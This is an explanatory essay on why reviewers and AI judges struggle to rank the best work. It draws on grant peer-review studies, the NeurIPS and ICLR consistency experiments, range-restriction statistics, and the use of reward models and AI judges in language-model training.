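# When evaluators cannot rank the best outputs reliably

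## Scores, error and the task of ranking the best

Funding agencies, scientific journals and the companies that train language models depend on people, and increasingly AI systems, to score work or choose the better of two pieces. These evaluators can usually tell sound work from weak work but have much more trouble ranking the best pieces. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed 52 published experiments on scientific evaluation and concluded that peer review filters out unacceptable submissions more reliably than it ranks the better ones.

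A panel with ten good proposals and money for two has to separate the second-best from the third-best, and the gap between them may be tiny. The choice would be easy if eight of the ten were poor. A developer training a language model faces the same problem when the model has written two excellent answers to one question and the training procedure requires a preference between them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on such training, Lambert (2025) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asks which is better, a question with no answer to look up.

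### Quality plus error

The standard way to think about this starts from a very simple model:

score = latent quality + reviewer error

Latent quality is the merit that reviewers try to score but nobody observes directly. Error is whatever else affects the score. In the basic model, errors average zero and are independent across reviewers.

Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. With variance (the average squared distance from the mean) as the measure of spread, the reliability of a single reviewer is

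R = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + variance of error)

Under the model, R also equals the correlation between two independent reviewers' ratings of the same items. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) explains that a reliability of 0.4 means that two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscripts correlate at 0.4, or equivalently that differences between manuscripts account for 40% of the variance in the ratings.

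Some numbers help. Suppose that on a 100-point scale the latent quality of proposals has a variance of 40, and each reviewer's error has a variance of 60. R is then 40/100, or 0.4. In points, a typical proposal sits about 6 from the average, and a typical reviewer misses the truth by nearly 8. Now average three independent reviewers. The spread in quality stays at 40, the error variance drops to 60/3 = 20, and the reliability of the average is 40/60, or 0.67. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result for any number of reviewers n:

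Rₙ = nR ÷ (1 + (n − 1)R)

Ten reviewers would bring the figure to 0.87, and it would take fourteen to pass 0.9. Few panels can find fourteen qualified people to read each proposal.

With a reliability of 0.67 and normally distributed errors, the three-reviewer average ranks the better of two proposals first about 99 times in 100 when they lie 15 points apart in latent quality. When they lie 3 points apart, it does so about 68 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, but their errors are larger relative to the smaller gap. Measured reliability falls for the same reason when a panel compares only items of similar quality, an effect called range restriction.

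### Agreement, accuracy, prediction and selection

People who argue about whether evaluation "works" often mean different things. Some mean agreement between reviewers, which reliability measures, and others mean accuracy, or how closely scores follow latent quality. In the basic model, accuracy rises with reliability. The correlation between a score and latent quality is the square root of the reliability, which gives 0.63 for one reviewer in the example and 0.82 for three. This relationship holds only because the model assumes that each reviewer's error is independent.

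Suppose instead that reviewers share a bias, say toward polished prose or famous laboratories, and that it accounts for half of the total error variance, which is still 60. Two reviewers' scores now correlate at 0.7, because the coefficient counts anything they have in common as agreement. Each reviewer's accuracy is still 0.63. An administrator who looked only at reliability would think the panel had improved a great deal, but the accuracy of the three-reviewer average has fallen from 0.82 to 0.71. Adding more reviewers with the same bias could not raise it above 0.76.

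AI judges (language models that score or compare outputs) can make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide, for 1,000 items, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent voters of similar skill. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. Kohli deliberately included many items on which those annotators had split, so a few of the shared errors may be defensible readings, though it is unlikely that all of them are.

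A consistency statistic can also fail to reflect a judge's errors. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. Zhu then computed a coefficient for how consistent the ten verdicts on each answer were with one another. This differs from inter-rater reliability, but people read it in much the same way. The coefficient was almost the same for the judge (0.5223) as for a perfect marker (0.5231), even though 4.72% of the judge's verdicts were wrong, nearly always because it gave credit for a point that the answer did not contain. Zhu acknowledges that the match was so close partly by luck, because the judge's errors happened to cluster in a way that kept the coefficient from dropping.

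Reviewers can also disagree without being inaccurate. Suppose a proposal's quality is the sum of two unrelated things, the soundness of its method and the importance of its question. A statistician scores only the method and a clinician scores only the importance, both perfectly. Their scores have zero correlation, but the average of the two ranks every proposal correctly. If a second statistician replaced the clinician, the two reviewers would agree perfectly, but the correlation between their average score and overall quality would drop to 0.71 (assuming the two parts vary equally).

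That example is artificially simple, but several authors think something similar happens in real review. Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, objected to treating low reliability as damning, since experts may reasonably differ over how to interpret and apply the same criteria. Boudreau argues that specialists notice different features of a submission, and that this matters most at the frontier of knowledge, where they share the fewest conventions. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), variation between grant reviewers is often systematic, with different reviewers stressing different aspects of a proposal. *Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing* (2024) provides some direct evidence of a benefit, finding that the reviews of more diverse groups overlapped less and covered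 more of the paper. None of this shows how much of the disagreement in any given panel is useful, and Lee held that nobody would know until someone did that analysis.

Predictive validity, a separate matter, is how well a score forecasts a later outcome, such as citations. Boudreau points out that importance and long-run impact cannot be observed at the time of review, even for a finished paper, so a reviewer is always partly forecasting. Such outcomes are also imperfect measures of merit. Citations also depend on fashion, so a reviewer could judge merit well and forecast them badly, while one who simply favoured famous names might forecast them rather well. Noise in the scores limits prediction too. In the example above, even a flawless measure of latent quality would correlate at only 0.63 with one reviewer's scores.

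Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, worked out how often a panel picks the wrong items. If latent quality and errors follow bell curves, this depends only on the reliability of the averaged scores and the fraction selected. For 2,076 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, with a single-reviewer reliability of 0.34, an average of 2.79 reviewers and 18% of applications selected, about 40% of the selected applications would fall outside the true top 18%. They treat that as a lower bound, because the calculation assumes that reviewers have no shared bias and are scoring the right thing. It also leaves out anything an agency considers besides the scores. For a large pool scored like the proposals in the example, with a reliability of 0.67 and a fifth funded, the same method puts about one in three funded proposals outside the true top fifth.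 Most such mistakes happen close to the cut-off, so an error count does not measure how much quality was lost.

### How feedback reaches a language model

Developers train language models on preferences largely because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it in statistical terms close to those above. A developer first trains a model on example answers so that it follows instructions. Annotators then see two of its answers to the same prompt and pick one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, typically a language model whose final layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward r. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the rewards to the choices:

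probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. A gap of 3 in reward means that annotators pick the better answer about 95% of the time, and a gap of 0.2 means about 55%. This is the same problem as the panel's, except that a latent reward replaces latent quality and the error can't be observed separately from the choice. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they use the same formula.

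The label often carries less information than the annotator had. Lambert describes an eight-point scale on which annotators could mark how strongly they preferred an answer. The developers then reduced these ratings to a record of which answer won. The resulting data therefore doesn't distinguish a nearly arbitrary choice between two excellent answers from a clear preference for a good answer over a bad one.

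A developer can use a reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because hard training against a flawed score can raise the score while real quality falls (over-optimization). In best-of-n, the unchanged language model produces n answers to the prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This resembles a grant panel choosing one winner from n proposals, and when the language model is good, most of the candidates will be good too.

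Zhu cites work by Landesberg showing that a judge's overall agreement with people can be a misleading guide to how well it does at best-of-n selection. A judge could have high overall agreement because it gets the easy pairs right, yet be close to guessing among the top few answers, which are the only ones that matter for the selection.

AI judges can replace the annotators at any of these steps. They can label pairs for a reward model, or their scores can serve directly as the reward, often with a rubric (a checklist of criteria written for the prompt). They are appealing because they are much cheaper. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, and the price of one AI preference at less than a cent. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program instead of a judge to check whether the answer is correct. This removes much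 of the noise, but Liu and colleagues note that such checks usually capture only a narrow part of what makes an answer good.

### Random and systematic error

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to AI judges, distinguishes random errors, which make repeated measurements inconsistent, from systematic errors, which shift measurements away from what they are supposed to measure. Averaging more measurements reduces random error. In the grant example, its variance fell from 60 with one reviewer to 20 with three and 6 with ten. Training a reward model has a similar effect even when only one annotator has seen each pair, because it pools thousands of different comparisons and careless choices tend to cancel out.

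Collecting more data does not remove systematic error. Lambert lists several kinds found in preference data, including a bias towards long answers and towards answers that flatter the user. If annotators prefer long answers, ten thousand more comparisons from the same annotators will only make the reward model reproduce that preference more accurately.

Whether an error counts as random depends on who else is in the pool. One reviewer's dislike of a certain method is systematic for that reviewer, but it washes out across a panel with varied tastes. A dislike that the whole panel shares does not. Kohli put a number on this for the nine AI judges, using a formula for how many independent votes a panel is worth:

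effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.391, nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar judges would exceed about 2.6. The denominator has the same form as the one in the Spearman–Brown formula, where a high correlation is desirable because it is between scores and reflects shared quality. Because φ measures correlation between errors, a high value means that extra judges add less. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best single member on 71.8%. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared error. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may err less often, but that alone would not make their remaining errors independent.

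Asking one AI judge the same question ten times helps even less, since repetition averages away only the randomness in how that judge generates text. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Human bias is low only by comparison, since people tend to favor long or flattering answers. If the rule is roughly right, a developer who chose between the two by agreement alone would tend to choose the AI labels, regardless of their bias.

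## How often reviewers agree on grants and papers

In the grant example above, each reviewer had a reliability of 0.4, which is generous. In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues gathered 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and found single-reviewer reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29. Applications usually got three to five reviews, which raised the reliability of the average score to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common benchmark for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

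Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that a funder who adjusted for how harsh or lenient each reviewer generally was would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement depended on the application, or on how a particular reviewer read it. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed somewhat more than others, which the researchers had not predicted. Experts may notice more things that are open to dispute, or funders may send them the hardest applications.

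### Reviewing NIH applications again

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reported a much worse result. They recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications that the agency had funded. The reviewers produced 83 ratings, or about three per application. The estimated reliability of a single rating was 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Even at the top of that interval, the average of three reviewers' ratings would have a reliability of only 0.33. The written critiques showed no agreement either, and reviewers who listed similar numbers of strengths and weaknesses gave different scores.

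Other writers have since cited this as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary, but Pier and colleagues said they could not tell whether the result would hold for a whole pool of applications. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, argue that an estimate of zero is quite likely whenever a study includes only the best applications. The figure of 0.34 that Bartoš and Martinková used came from NIH applications across the full range. Pier and colleagues' reviewers sat on four mock panels, and Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report that discussion increased agreement within each panel but not between panels.

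A second experiment used a wider range of proposals and many more reviews of each. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) analysed scores from 412 scientists who each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, so each proposal had about 26 reviewers. NIH had funded half of the proposals on first submission. The other half were first versions that NIH had rejected but later funded after revision.

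NIH's own panels had given the funded half an average score of 1.9 and the unfunded half 3.9, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. The new reviewers saw much less difference between proposals. For overall impact, the score that matters most for funding, Forscher and colleagues estimated that three reviewers have a reliability of 0.2 and that it would take twelve to reach 0.5. Both figures correspond to a reliability of about 0.08 for one reviewer under the Spearman–Brown formula. Part of the original two-point gap was probably luck, since the study sorted proposals by NIH's decisions and a proposal that drew lenient reviewers was more likely to be funded.

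This estimate is based on 26 reviews per proposal, so a small sample is a much less likely explanation for it than for the zero in the Pier experiment. However, NIH eventually funded some version of all 48 proposals, so the really weak ones were missing. The reviewers also worked alone, without the discussion that normally follows.

Agreement varied a lot depending on what reviewers were asked to rate. They agreed least about a proposal's significance, and it would take 17 reviewers to rank proposals dependably on it (a reliability of 0.5). They agreed most about the investigator, with a reliability of about 0.35 for three reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suspect that people judge investigators by counting publications and past grants, which is easy to do consistently but may have little to do with the project's merit.

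### Close scores, different decisions

Some studies report that reviewers agree well. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found high agreement among the experts who scored applications for European Union fellowships and training grants, and suggested that the high quality of the proposals was part of the reason. One of their measures was how far each reviewer's score lay from the group's average. By that measure, reviewers who score every proposal between 85 and 90 agree very well, even if they rank the proposals completely differently.

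Reviewers at the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, agreed more closely than those at the other three funders, with scores just over half a point from the average on a seven-point scale. But the foundation also had the lowest reliability, 0.18, because its applications differed so little in score.

Small differences in score matter most near a cut-off. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers scored applications from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with anything below 2.0 treated as fundable. The pairs agreed on whether to fund an application for 81–82% of the poorer ones but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, even though their scores for the top-scoring ones were closer together. A half-point gap between a fair score and a deficient one seldom changes the decision, but a gap between 1.7 and 2.2 does.

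### Two committees at NeurIPS

The organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice measured how much acceptance decisions depend on who makes them. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly split the reviewers into two committees and had each separately review the same random sample of about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

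That was roughly what people had expected. Cortes had guessed 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median answer on a public forecasting site was around 30%. But many researchers were upset when the result was put another way, that the other committee would have rejected half of the accepted papers.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. This time they made a new random split of reviewers for each duplicated paper, and did not tell the reviewers that a second copy existed. Of 882 papers, both committees accepted 99, and they disagreed on 203 (23.0%). The conference had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but the chairs found no sign that its decisions had become less consistent.

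The authors knew about the experiment, which may have slightly affected the results. For 50 papers they replied only to the reviewers of the copy with the better scores. The duplicated papers also had a lower acceptance rate than the rest, 22.7% against 25.8%.

### From 23% disagreement to 50% turnover

The disagreement rate counts every paper, including those that both committees rejected. In 2021 there were 580 of these, including 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and they make the committees look consistent. An author with an accepted paper wants to know how likely another committee would have been to accept it too, which the disagreement rate doesn't measure.

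One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, which makes 401 acceptances. In 203 of those cases the other committee said no, and 203/401 is 50.6%. This is the turnover, the share of the accepted list that would change if the conference ran its review again with new reviewers. Each disputed paper appears on exactly one of the two lists, so on average each list contains half of them, which gives

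turnover = disagreement rate ÷ (2 × acceptance rate)

In 2021, the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, and the acceptance rate was 22.7%. The turnover, meaning the share of papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected, was therefore 0.230/(2 × 0.227), or 51%. If both committees had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1% and the turnover would have been 77.3%.

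The formula also explains why early accounts of the 2014 experiment overestimated turnover. Commentators knew the disagreement rate but had to infer how many papers both committees had accepted. According to Computational Complexity's *The NIPS Experiment* (2014), Price (2014) put the number at about 16 in *the nips experiment*, which implied a turnover of 57%. John Langford, writing on the blog of Communications of the ACM, got about 60% from a disagreement rate of 26% and the conference's overall acceptance rate of 22%. The two committees actually accepted 43 and 44 of the experiment's 166 papers, or 26%, and 22 papers were accepted by both. With 43 disputed papers out of 87 acceptances, turnover was 49%.

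These numbers are imprecise. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true turnover in 2014 could have been anywhere from 36% to 62% because the sample was so small. That range includes the higher of Price's and Langford's figures. The 2021 experiment had five times as many papers, so it is better evidence that turnover is about half.

### What the committees disagreed about

Many disputed papers were close calls. After the 2021 review, the chairs showed the senior members of each committee what the other committee had written and asked for their opinion. In 48% of the answers, they called the paper borderline and said there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other one had been right. If close calls don't count as disagreements, the 2021 disagreement rate drops from 23% to 16%.

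The remaining cases were more serious. Sometimes the committees valued a contribution differently, and sometimes only one noticed an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so an organizer who saw only one committee would have had no sign of a problem.

The 2014 data suggest that, more generally, agreement within a committee can overstate the reliability of its scores. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a statistical model to about 6,000 scores and, after correcting for how harshly each reviewer scored, attributed half of the variation to opinions that only one reviewer held. That implies a reliability of 0.5 per reviewer, so the average scores of two independent groups of three reviewers should correlate at 0.75. The two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55, which corresponds to a reliability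 of roughly 0.29 per reviewer. One plausible explanation is that committee members influence one another when they discuss a paper and come to share opinions that a second committee would not have.

### Orals and spotlights

NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for oral presentations or, one step down, spotlights. In 2021, it selected 315 of the 2,334 accepted papers. Among the papers that both committees reviewed, one committee chose 29 for an oral or a spotlight and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Chance would have produced about 1. If reviewers could recognize excellence more easily than they could judge borderline work, the two committees should have agreed most on these selections.

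*The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, the chairs' first account of the results, reports that more than half of the papers either committee picked as spotlights were rejected by the other (13 of 25 and 13 of 23). The other committee accepted all six papers picked for orals, but only as ordinary posters. Altogether, the other committee rejected 26 of the 54 highlighted papers, or 48%, compared with 51% of the ordinary posters. A committee's decision to highlight a paper therefore barely helped predict whether a second committee would accept it. However, the sample is too small to rule out a modest advantage for highlighted papers, and the organizers chose them partly for their appeal to a broad audience, which is not quite the same as merit.

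Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers of each paper, had also marked which decisions could easily have gone the other way. Beygelzimer and colleagues used those marks to work out what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more lenient.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement rate | Turnover | Turnover if random | Improvement over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
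| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.8% | 88.8% | 96.9% | 8% |
| Actual list without borderline posters | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 25% |
| Actual list | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 77.3% | 35% |
| Actual list plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 35% |

The strictest conference has the lowest disagreement rate only because both committees would reject nearly everything, and it has by far the highest turnover. Some of that turnover is unavoidable, because turnover under random selection also rises when there are fewer places. The last column adjusts for this and still falls from 35% to 8%. The chairs concluded that making NeurIPS much more selective would make it more arbitrary, while making it more lenient would hardly reduce the arbitrariness.

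Turnover can be higher among the top papers even if reviewers judge excellent papers as reliably as ordinary ones. In 2021 the committees' average scores correlated at 0.586. If scores follow a bell curve, that correlation alone implies a turnover of about 49% when a conference accepts 22.7% of papers, very close to the observed turnover. With the same correlation but an acceptance rate of 3.1%, turnover rises to about 74%. The observed 89% was higher still, but it rests on just three papers that both committees selected, where this calculation would predict about seven.

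### Five years of ratings at ICLR

The most recent evidence comes from another large machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Its organizers publish reviewers' ratings, so although they have not run a two-committee experiment, outsiders can compare how much ratings of the same paper differ with how much papers differ from one another. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) used the first-round ratings, which reviewers give before any discussion. They estimate that two reviewers' underlying opinions of the same paper correlated at 0.27 in 2023. The correlation fell every year, to 0.19 for the 2027 conference, whose first ratings came out in autumn 2026. Over the same period, the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458.

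Reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less in 2025 than in 2023, so careless reviewing by an overworked crowd doesn't seem to explain the drop in reliability. But the ratings of different papers moved closer together. The estimated variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, and clear-accept ratings dropped from 12.0% to 7.8% of the total. A similar amount of disagreement therefore made papers harder to rank reliably. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether the share of outstanding papers shrank or reviewers became reluctant to give high ratings.

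To see what this would mean for decisions, they simulated a conference with each year's level of noise, number of reviews and rating scale. It accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings, matching ICLR's acceptance rate in 2024 and 2025. With 2023's settings, it rejected a paper in the top tenth by quality 13% of the time, compared with 17% for 2026 and 25% for 2027. A rerun with new reviewers would have accepted 56% of the same papers in 2023 and 47% in 2027. On the scale used in the table, that is an improvement over random selection of about 36% in 2023, similar to NeurIPS, and about 22% in 2027. Most of the sudden drop in 2027 came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

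These are estimates from a model. Nobody has counted the good papers that ICLR rejected, and the conference had not yet decided which 2027 papers to accept when the researchers collected their data on 6 November 2026. "Quality" in the model means whatever a paper's reviewers have in common, which includes any prejudice they all share. The real share of excellent papers rejected could be higher or lower than 25%.

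### First-round and final ratings

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used ratings of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 to simulate two committees for each year. Huang estimated that the committees would disagree on 20–25% of the papers that reached a decision, and found no robust trend in that rate. It rose by 0.25 percentage points a year, well within what chance could produce. With the number of reviewers fixed at two, the rise was 0.62 points a year and statistically significant, but it fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant when Huang included withdrawn papers.

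The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Huang's data end in 2025, before the worst of the decline that Arbuzov and colleagues report. More importantly, Huang used final ratings, which reviewers give after reading the authors' replies and each other's comments. Like Huang, Arbuzov and colleagues found no trend in final ratings, which they examined for 2018 to 2025.

First-round ratings show how much one person's independent reading reveals about a paper. Final ratings are closer to what the conference bases its decisions on, so they are suited to testing whether the whole process has become less stable. But they aren't independent, because the reviewers have talked to each other. If one reviewer raises a low rating to match the others, agreement goes up whether or not that reviewer has learned anything about the paper. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' recorded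 ratings rose from 0.15 before discussion to 0.33 after it. At NeurIPS 2021, where a second committee provided an outside check, the correlation between the committees' average ratings rose only from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it.

Huang tested the method against NeurIPS 2021 and may have run into the same problem. Among papers that reached a decision, the real committees disagreed on 26.6%, while simulated committees of four reviewers disagreed on 21.9%. The gap could arise because the method treats agreement produced by discussion as evidence about the paper. Unpredictable choices by area chairs could also explain it. The main version of the simulation leaves these out, and adding them raised the simulated figure to 25.7%. Huang's flat trend is decent evidence that ICLR's final ratings did not become much noisier up to 2025, but it doesn't show that individual reviewers were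 still telling papers apart as well as before.

### How far this is from a lottery

Conference review is more consistent than a literal lottery, although researchers often call it a lottery and Huang used the word in a title. At NeurIPS 2021, two committees both accepted 99 of the same papers, whereas random selection would have produced about 46 shared acceptances. A paper that one committee had accepted had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first had rejected. Similarly, the committees in the smaller 2014 experiment shared 22 acceptances, where chance would have produced about 11.

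The grant studies are less clear-cut. The Pier experiment is consistent with no agreement, at least among applications good enough to fund. The Norwegian reliabilities are low, but they come from tens of thousands of applications and are far above zero.

Even in the worst year of the ICLR simulation, the typical accepted paper was better than 75% of submissions, while the typical rejected paper was better than only 38%. About a fifth of accepted papers came from the bottom half of submissions, compared with the half expected under a lottery. A lottery that accepted 32% of papers would reject a paper in the top tenth 68% of the time, compared with 25% in the simulation.

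## Why agreement falls when only the best are compared

The lowest reliabilities so far came from applications that NIH eventually funded, a group that excluded the weakest work. That exclusion alone would reduce agreement. A statistics tutorial, *Restricted Range*, illustrates the effect with 147 workers for whom two measurements correlated at 0.63. Among the 73 workers with the strongest grip, the correlation was only 0.47, although they were measured just as carefully.

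Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) explain in *When zero may not be zero* that the same thing happens in grant review. Dropping the weaker proposals reduces the variance between proposals but leaves reviewers' errors as large as before, so reliability falls. If the remaining proposals were all equally good, reliability would be zero however carefully reviewers read them.

### Working it out for a bell curve

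Take the proposals from the earlier example, with a quality variance of 40, an error variance of 60 and a single-reviewer reliability R of 0.40. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve and that someone who could see it directly kept only the best share p of the pool. The fraction of the quality variance left would be

fraction left = 1 + zλ − λ², where λ = φ(z) ÷ p

Here z is the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. For the best fifth, z is 0.84 and λ is 1.40, which leaves 22% of the variance, or 8.7. Then

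R = 8.7 ÷ (8.7 + 60) = 0.13

| Part of the pool | Quality variance | R, one reviewer | R, average of three | Reviewers needed for 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 40 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Best half | 14.5 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 9 |
| Best fifth | 8.7 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 14 |
| Best tenth | 6.8 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 18 |
| Middle fifth | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | about 140 |

Within the best fifth, a panel would need 14 reviewers to match what three achieve over the whole pool. Agreement is far lower in the middle fifth (last row), because average proposals sit even closer together on a bell curve than excellent ones do. Any narrow slice of the pool would show low agreement, so a low figure for the best fifth doesn't mean that excellence is especially hard to recognize.

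The calculation assumes that reviewers' errors are the same size at the top as elsewhere, and Erosheva and colleagues warn that this is probably false in real review. In their data, reviewers of the same proposal disagreed most in the middle of the range. Smaller errors at the top would reduce the fall in reliability, but the error variance in the best fifth would have to drop from 60 to about 13 to prevent it entirely.

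Agreement can even rise after weak proposals are removed, if the way people score also changes. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, analysed 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The first reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24 on average. Funding panel members then scored only the applications that survived that round, and their scores correlated at 0.38. But the panel members had read the first reviewers' scores and comments, so they weren't judging independently. Each member also scored many applications, which may have led them to use the scale more consistently.

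### Estimates of zero in real data

Erosheva and colleagues used two sets of scores that covered both strong and weak applications: 2,076 applications to NIH and 72 reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS). They report reliabilities of 0.61 for NIH and 0.64 for AIBS, but those are for the average of three reviewers' scores. For a single reviewer, the reliabilities are 0.34 and 0.37. By the rule of thumb they cite, the single-reviewer figures are poor (below 0.4) and the three-reviewer figures are good (0.6 to 0.74).

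They then ranked the applications by average score and recalculated the single-reviewer reliability for smaller and smaller slices from the top of the ranking. In both data sets the estimate fell to zero once the slice held less than about 70% of the applications. For slices taken from the bottom, it was zero only when the slice held less than about 45%. Reviewers may be better at telling weak applications apart, or weak applications may differ more from one another.

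Zero agreement for the best 70% is much more drastic than anything in the table above. Most of the difference probably comes from how the slices were made. Erosheva and colleagues could not observe true quality, so they picked the top applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) studied this problem in job selection in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*. They simulated two test scores that correlated at 0.50. When they kept the candidates in the top half on the sum of the two scores, the correlation dropped to 0.05. In the top 30% it would be −0.15. When they instead kept the top half on a third, related test, the correlation dropped only to 0.42.

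A candidate with a low score on one test can reach the top half only with a very high score on the other, so the selected group contains many candidates whose two scores differ widely. Likewise, an application that one reviewer disliked reaches the top group only if the others loved it, so the reviewers appear to disagree about good applications.

The same arithmetic applies to NIH. With a single-reviewer reliability of 0.34, three reviewers per application and normally distributed scores, the expected correlation between two reviewers falls to zero among the top 55% or so of applications by average score, and to −0.17 among the top fifth. Among the fifth that are truly best, it would be about 0.10. The usual estimation methods never return a negative reliability, so they give zero instead. Erosheva and colleagues are right that agreement falls among the best applications, but selecting them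 by average score exaggerates the drop.

With few reviewers per proposal, the estimated reliability can also be zero when the true reliability is not. The usual method compares how much proposals' average scores vary with how much they would vary from reviewer error alone. If they vary less than that, the estimated variance in quality is zero, and so is the estimated reliability. This can easily happen by chance with two or three reviewers per proposal. For 25 proposals from the true best fifth of the example, each with three reviewers, the chance of a zero estimate is about one in six, even though the true reliability is 0.13.

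Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2012) give a simpler case in *Avoiding Boundary Estimates in Linear Mixed Models Through Weakly Informative Priors*. They simulated ten groups whose true averages had a standard deviation of 0.5, and measured each with an error of standard deviation 1. The standard estimate of the spread between groups was exactly zero in 37% of data sets. They point out that a zero estimate is usually very uncertain, so a researcher should not assume the true value is zero.

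### What low agreement at the top implies

Neither problem fully accounts for the reliability of zero that Pier and colleagues found among funded NIH applications. Mismatched pairs are not an issue because different reviewers had chosen those applications. If NIH's original selection was perfect, new reviewers with the usual reliability of 0.34 should have had a reliability of about 0.10 on the funded applications. If the selection was only as accurate as the average of three independent scores, the funded applications would have varied more in quality, and the reliability should have been about 0.21. Pier and colleagues' confidence interval goes up to 0.14, so range restriction is enough to explain their result only if NIH had selected very well. Otherwise, their reviewers were probably noisier than NIH's usually are.

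Low agreement among winners can also be a sign of a good first selection. The better a funder is at removing weaker applications, the less a second group of reviewers has left to agree about. An estimate of zero agreement on the best applications is therefore poor evidence that the whole process is arbitrary. In the example, one reviewer has a reliability of 0.13 within the best fifth, yet three such reviewers sort the whole pool fairly well.

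A reliability of 0.61 over all applications is also weak evidence of how reliably reviewers can choose among a few excellent ones. In their shorter paper on local and global reliability, Erosheva and colleagues acknowledge that this choice matters when a funder supports fewer than 10% of applications. They ask researchers to label any reliability from a restricted pool as "local". The local figure is the relevant one for a panel that sees only a shortlist, or for an AI judge comparing several answers from a strong model. A funder that picks directly from the whole pool needs to consider the global reliability together with the share of applications it funds.

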